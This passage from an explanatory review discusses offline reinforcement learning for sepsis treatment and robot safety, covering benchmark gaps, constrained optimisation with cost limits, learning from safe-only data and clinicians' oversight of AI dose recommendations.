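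The way researchers prepare the records can also mislead them. Sepsis studies commonly group events into four-hour intervals. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined this practice using insulin. Suppose a patient's glucose rises at ten past one and a nurse increases the insulin ten minutes later. If both events fall in the same interval, the usual preparation pairs the insulin with glucose readings from the previous interval, so the insulin seems to have caused the rise that prompted it. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected over 70 per cent of such pairs.

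They then trained policies on records from 30 virtual diabetes patients and tested them in the simulator that had produced the records. When the data were grouped into four-hour intervals, every trained policy did worse than the one that had generated the data. But Fitted Q-evaluation on data grouped into two- or four-hour intervals predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate. The virtual patients' decision times were random, whereas a nurse acts sooner when a patient gets worse, so the size of the error may differ in a hospital. The training and the evaluation shared the same mistake, and a retrospective study could not have revealed it.

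Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare papers on offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used simulators, and three tested their policies in prospective human trials, one of them on insulin.

The largest recent sepsis study is retrospective too. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Each hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. Its reward combines survival, blood pressure, lactate, an organ failure score and the dose of norepinephrine.

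The rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the external patients, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. Using weighted importance sampling, the rule was estimated to score 31 points higher than the doctors' decisions on the reward scale (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). Hours in which doctors acted as the rule recommended were also associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81).

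This is better evidence than a single database could provide, but several details weaken it:

- Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it, only 338, or 14 per cent, received it in the recommended hour.
- In the 628 patients held back from the original California data, the estimated advantage was 15 points with an interval of −48 to 129.
- The results were not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward the same weight.

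The last point matters because a user with a new preference would change how much each outcome counts, and the statistical support disappeared after one simple change of this kind.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the lower mortality. This *E-value* comes from a risk ratio. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio is a usual approximation, which gives 0.90 here, or 1.11 when inverted. The E-value is then

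$$1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times (1.11 - 1)} \approx 1.46$$

Another factor could explain the whole association between departing from the rule and dying if it raised the chance of each by 46 per cent, even after the researchers' adjustments. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either might have an effect that large. However, the researchers found no sign of a problem when they ran tests with deliberately meaningless treatments and outcomes.

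Earlier randomised trials give some reason for caution. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study for intensive care doctors, notes that trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

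One such trial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, compares two starting times at the Cleveland Clinic, using software to prompt the doctors. If early treatment helps, that will support starting earlier, as the learned rule generally recommends. But the trial won't test the rule itself, which sets a different starting time for each patient.

Some newer systems use language models, which creates another difficulty for evaluation. Importance weights require the probability that the new policy gives each treatment, and a model that writes free-form advice doesn't provide it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) therefore has its system choose from a fixed set of treatments using a formula that gives each treatment a known probability. The system writes its explanation only after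 choosing, so the explanation can't change the treatment. The known probabilities make evaluation possible, but the records still contain outcomes only for treatments that patients received.

### When the benchmark has to guess

A benchmark can hide that gap. *ICU-Sepsis* is a simulated hospital built from real records, with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. It estimates a treatment's effect from the records only if doctors used it more than 20 times in that state, which is true of 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, about one in eight. For the rest, it uses the average effect of the treatments that passed this threshold in the same state.

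In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) compared this with the assumption that every rarely recorded treatment is fatal. The table shows survival rates. The last column gives the rate if the first rarely recorded treatment always saves the patient, which is the survival rate under the fatal assumption plus the chance of using such a treatment. BCQ is a version of Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which keeps a policy close to recorded actions.

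| Policy | Chance of using a rarely recorded treatment | Such treatments are fatal | They have average effects | They always save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, well-recorded treatments only | 0 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
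| Random treatment | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Under the benchmark's usual assumption, choosing treatments at random appears to work about as well as the doctors' choices. This absurd result comes almost entirely from invented data.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of a policy's possible values. If the benchmark's estimates for well-recorded treatments are taken as given, one policy is certain to beat another when its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. The best restricted policy's lowest possible value, 0.875, exceeds the highest for unrestricted BCQ, 0.838, but not the highest for the doctors, 0.892. Of all comparisons involving a policy that uses rarely recorded treatments, only 6.6 per cent have a certain winner. This rises to 46.3 per cent if such treatments are assumed to be no better than the average of the others.

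Half the comparisons that depend on that assumption fail if the rare treatments have just 9 per cent of their largest possible benefit. A benefit that small is plausible, because a doctor who uses a rare treatment may well have a good reason.

Alif and colleagues used a different sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they used the exact effects of the well-recorded treatments, none of the 152,237 comparisons that passed the test was wrong. When they estimated those effects from data, as in a real benchmark, about one in ten was wrong. The ranges therefore account for missing treatments, but not for errors in the estimated effects of treatments that doctors did use.

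Restricting a policy to well-recorded treatments narrows its range of possible values to one, which makes the restriction attractive for safety. But ICU-Sepsis can't show how much benefit the restriction gives up, because under either way of filling the gaps, the best restricted policy is automatically the best policy overall, whatever the rare treatments would really do.

### Setting a limit on harm

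Staying close to the records does not by itself express what the user considers dangerous. A more explicit approach gives each step a cost c as well as a reward r, and looks for

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le d$$

where d is the most cost the user will accept. The usual way to solve this puts a price λ on cost and maximises V_r − λV_c. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

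Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, with a return of 10 and a cost of 5, or slowly, with a return of 7 and a cost of 1. Driving slowly scores higher when the weight on cost, λ, is above 0.75. If the average cost is instead limited to 2, the best solution is to drive fast on a quarter of the trips, which gives an average cost of 2 and an average return of 7.75. Each fast trip still has a cost of 5, so a user who wants every trip to stay below 2 needs a different constraint.

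Offline, the cost is as uncertain as the return, so where data are scarce, a pessimistic method has to assume a high cost as well as a low return. If 20 recorded uses of an action led to no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. It takes 59 uses without an accident to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent.

Li and colleagues review several offline methods of this kind. One uses off-policy evaluation to check the cost while adjusting λ, and another makes pessimistic estimates of both return and cost. A third, the constrained Decision Transformer, takes the cost limit as an input, so the user can tighten it without retraining. This helps if a later user is more cautious, as long as both users mean the same thing by cost.

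A user might also teach the cost by comparing clips and picking the safer one. But comparisons alone can't set a limit, because adding a constant to the cost of every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the lower total. Suppose one cost model gives a careful ten-step clip a total of 1 and a risky one 3, while another adds 1 to every step, making the totals 11 and 13. With a limit of 5 per clip, both clips are under the limit in the first model and over it in the second.

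The user can settle this by judging some clips individually. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) combines comparisons that show what the user likes with labels that mark each clip as safe or unsafe. It trains the policy directly on both, without first fitting separate reward and cost models, so errors in those models can't add up. The labels still cover only what the clips show, and a robot speeding past an open door looks safe in any clip where nobody walks out.

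### Learning only from safe records

Li and colleagues argue that offline learning can produce a safe policy without an explicit safety constraint. In 2023 they showed that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm tends to stay within its data, which is the survival instinct described earlier. They reason that if the data contain only safe states, a policy that stays within those states will be safe, whatever reward it learned from.

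Their theorem limits how soon and how often the policy can leave the data:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(\text{policy has left the data by step } t) \le O(\iota)$$

Here ι is a small number that shrinks with more data and stronger pessimism. The result requires a safe policy that can stay within the recorded states and actions. The data need not come from safe policies, since unsafe states can be removed afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis ignores the difficulty of finding such a policy with a neural network.

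Discounting makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the left side is at most 0.05. A policy that is certain to leave the data at step 300 satisfies this bound, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 300 in half a minute.

Li and colleagues tested the claim on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards. Half use a simple point-shaped robot and half use a wheeled car. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero and trained ATAC, one of their pessimistic algorithms, on the rest. For each dataset, they compared ATAC with the best result from methods designed for safety, which used all the data and knew the cost limit. A normalised cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

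| Dataset | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | Best safety method's reward | Best safety method's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, push 1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Point, goal 1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Car, goal 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Car, button 1 | −0.06 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 1.60 |
| Point, circle 1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Car, circle 2 | 0.64 | 5.96 | 0.66 | 2.53 |

ATAC broke the limit on seven of the 16 datasets, and PSPI, the other pessimistic algorithm, broke it on ten. The best safety methods broke it on nine, so ATAC's record was competitive. But breaking the limit in four of eight tasks is poor for a car that has to avoid hazards.

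The passing results are also less reassuring than they seem. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to a total of 34.29, so the policy's total in the car's first goal task was about 34. That is just inside the limit, even though the filtered training data contained no cost. As in their other experiments, Li and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the algorithms' settings, this time picking those that gave the highest reward among the safe policies.

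ATAC did worst on the four circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for driving around a circle but must not cross certain boundaries. Li and colleagues suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods also did poorly. That explanation fits the car's results, but in the point robot's first circle task, the constrained Decision Transformer earned more reward than ATAC and stayed well within the limit. The full dataset must therefore have contained the information needed for safe driving, and deleting the boundary crossings may have removed some of it.

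An obvious objection to the whole approach is that removing unsafe records also removes the evidence of where the danger lies. After the deletion, an action that drove the robot over a boundary looks the same as a harmless action that nobody tried. Under Li and colleagues' theory, a pessimistic learner avoids both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. Li and colleagues add that collecting bad examples can be unethical, for instance if it means harming patients to learn how not to harm them, and that a supervisor can often step in before any damage occurs.

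The reply works if the learner identifies exactly where the data end, but a neural network does not do this precisely. If it has been trained on many transitions on the safe side of a boundary and none on the other, it may treat the first step across as similar to the safe ones. Keeping the unsafe records with a high penalty would correct that mistake directly, so deleting them seems wasteful where they already exist. Keeping them without a penalty is worse than deleting them, because the policy can then crash while staying within the data.

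Either way, someone has to know which records are unsafe *for the new user*. A hospital might have removed every record of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, while the new user's main concern is confusion in elderly patients, which nobody marked in the data.

### What to do when the data fall short

Steier recommends estimating coverage before using any offline policy. If coverage is poor, the developer should report a range of possible values and hold back the policy until more data are available. Until then, a person still has to treat the patient or operate the robot.

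Keeping the old policy is often reasonable. Its own records show how well it performs, without any weighting, if conditions haven't changed. The evaluator can also score those records with the new reward to see how badly the old policy fails the new user. If it misses the preference but harms nobody, little is lost by waiting to replace it. Waiting is harder to justify if the old policy is dangerous, as when the new preference is to stop giving a drug that causes falls.

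The new policy can act where the data support it and defer to a doctor or driver elsewhere. This depends on people noticing bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward. The doctors saw 228 dose recommendations for sepsis, a third of them unsafe.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. In a further 9 per cent of cases they asked for senior help, which would probably have caught the error. They also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations. The unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure, so subtler errors on a busy night would probably get through more often. The doctors paid no more attention to the on-screen explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

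In practice, unsafe advice should be much rarer than in that experiment. If 1 per cent of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did there, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about one stop in 36 would prevent harm. Doctors might then learn to ignore their own doubts, or stop using the system. Deferral is more promising if the system defers to doctors only where its data are sparse, and flags the gap before it makes a recommendation.

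A few supervised trials can help a lot when the uncertainty is narrow. The robot in the hallway needs to look behind only one door, and in the ten-state chain described earlier, 40 episodes of chosen actions could replace about a million random ones. In Pace and colleagues' sepsis simulator, new trials also cut the number of comparisons needed by two thirds.

In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, bringing all 15,587 poorly recorded combinations of state and treatment up to the threshold of 21 uses could take as many as 327,000 treatment decisions. Testing a policy that relies on one unusual treatment in one state would take at most 21. Testing only what the new policy would do therefore takes far fewer decisions than filling every gap, and it exposes fewer patients to treatments that nobody intends to use.

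Twenty-one uses are enough to estimate a large effect but not to establish safety. Even after 30 supervised trials without an accident, the true accident rate could be nearly 10 per cent. Confirming a small benefit is harder still, since a conventional trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 40 to 36 per cent.

Small tests can also mislead developers who use them to choose between policies. PSPI, for example, scored 101.1 during tuning but only 58.8 in the final hopping test. Li and colleagues had chosen its settings using only two training runs for each option, so the first score was probably partly luck, and selecting the best result made a lucky one more likely. The obvious remedy is to run a separate set of trials after the choice, if the budget allows it.

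The trials require that a supervisor can intervene in time and that any harm is reversible, as with a slow robot and a person at the stop button. If a drug's damage appears only after a month, neither condition is met, and it may be right to refuse a request that the data poorly support. A refusal is more useful if it specifies the missing evidence, such as records of a particular treatment in a particular type of patient, because another hospital may already have them.
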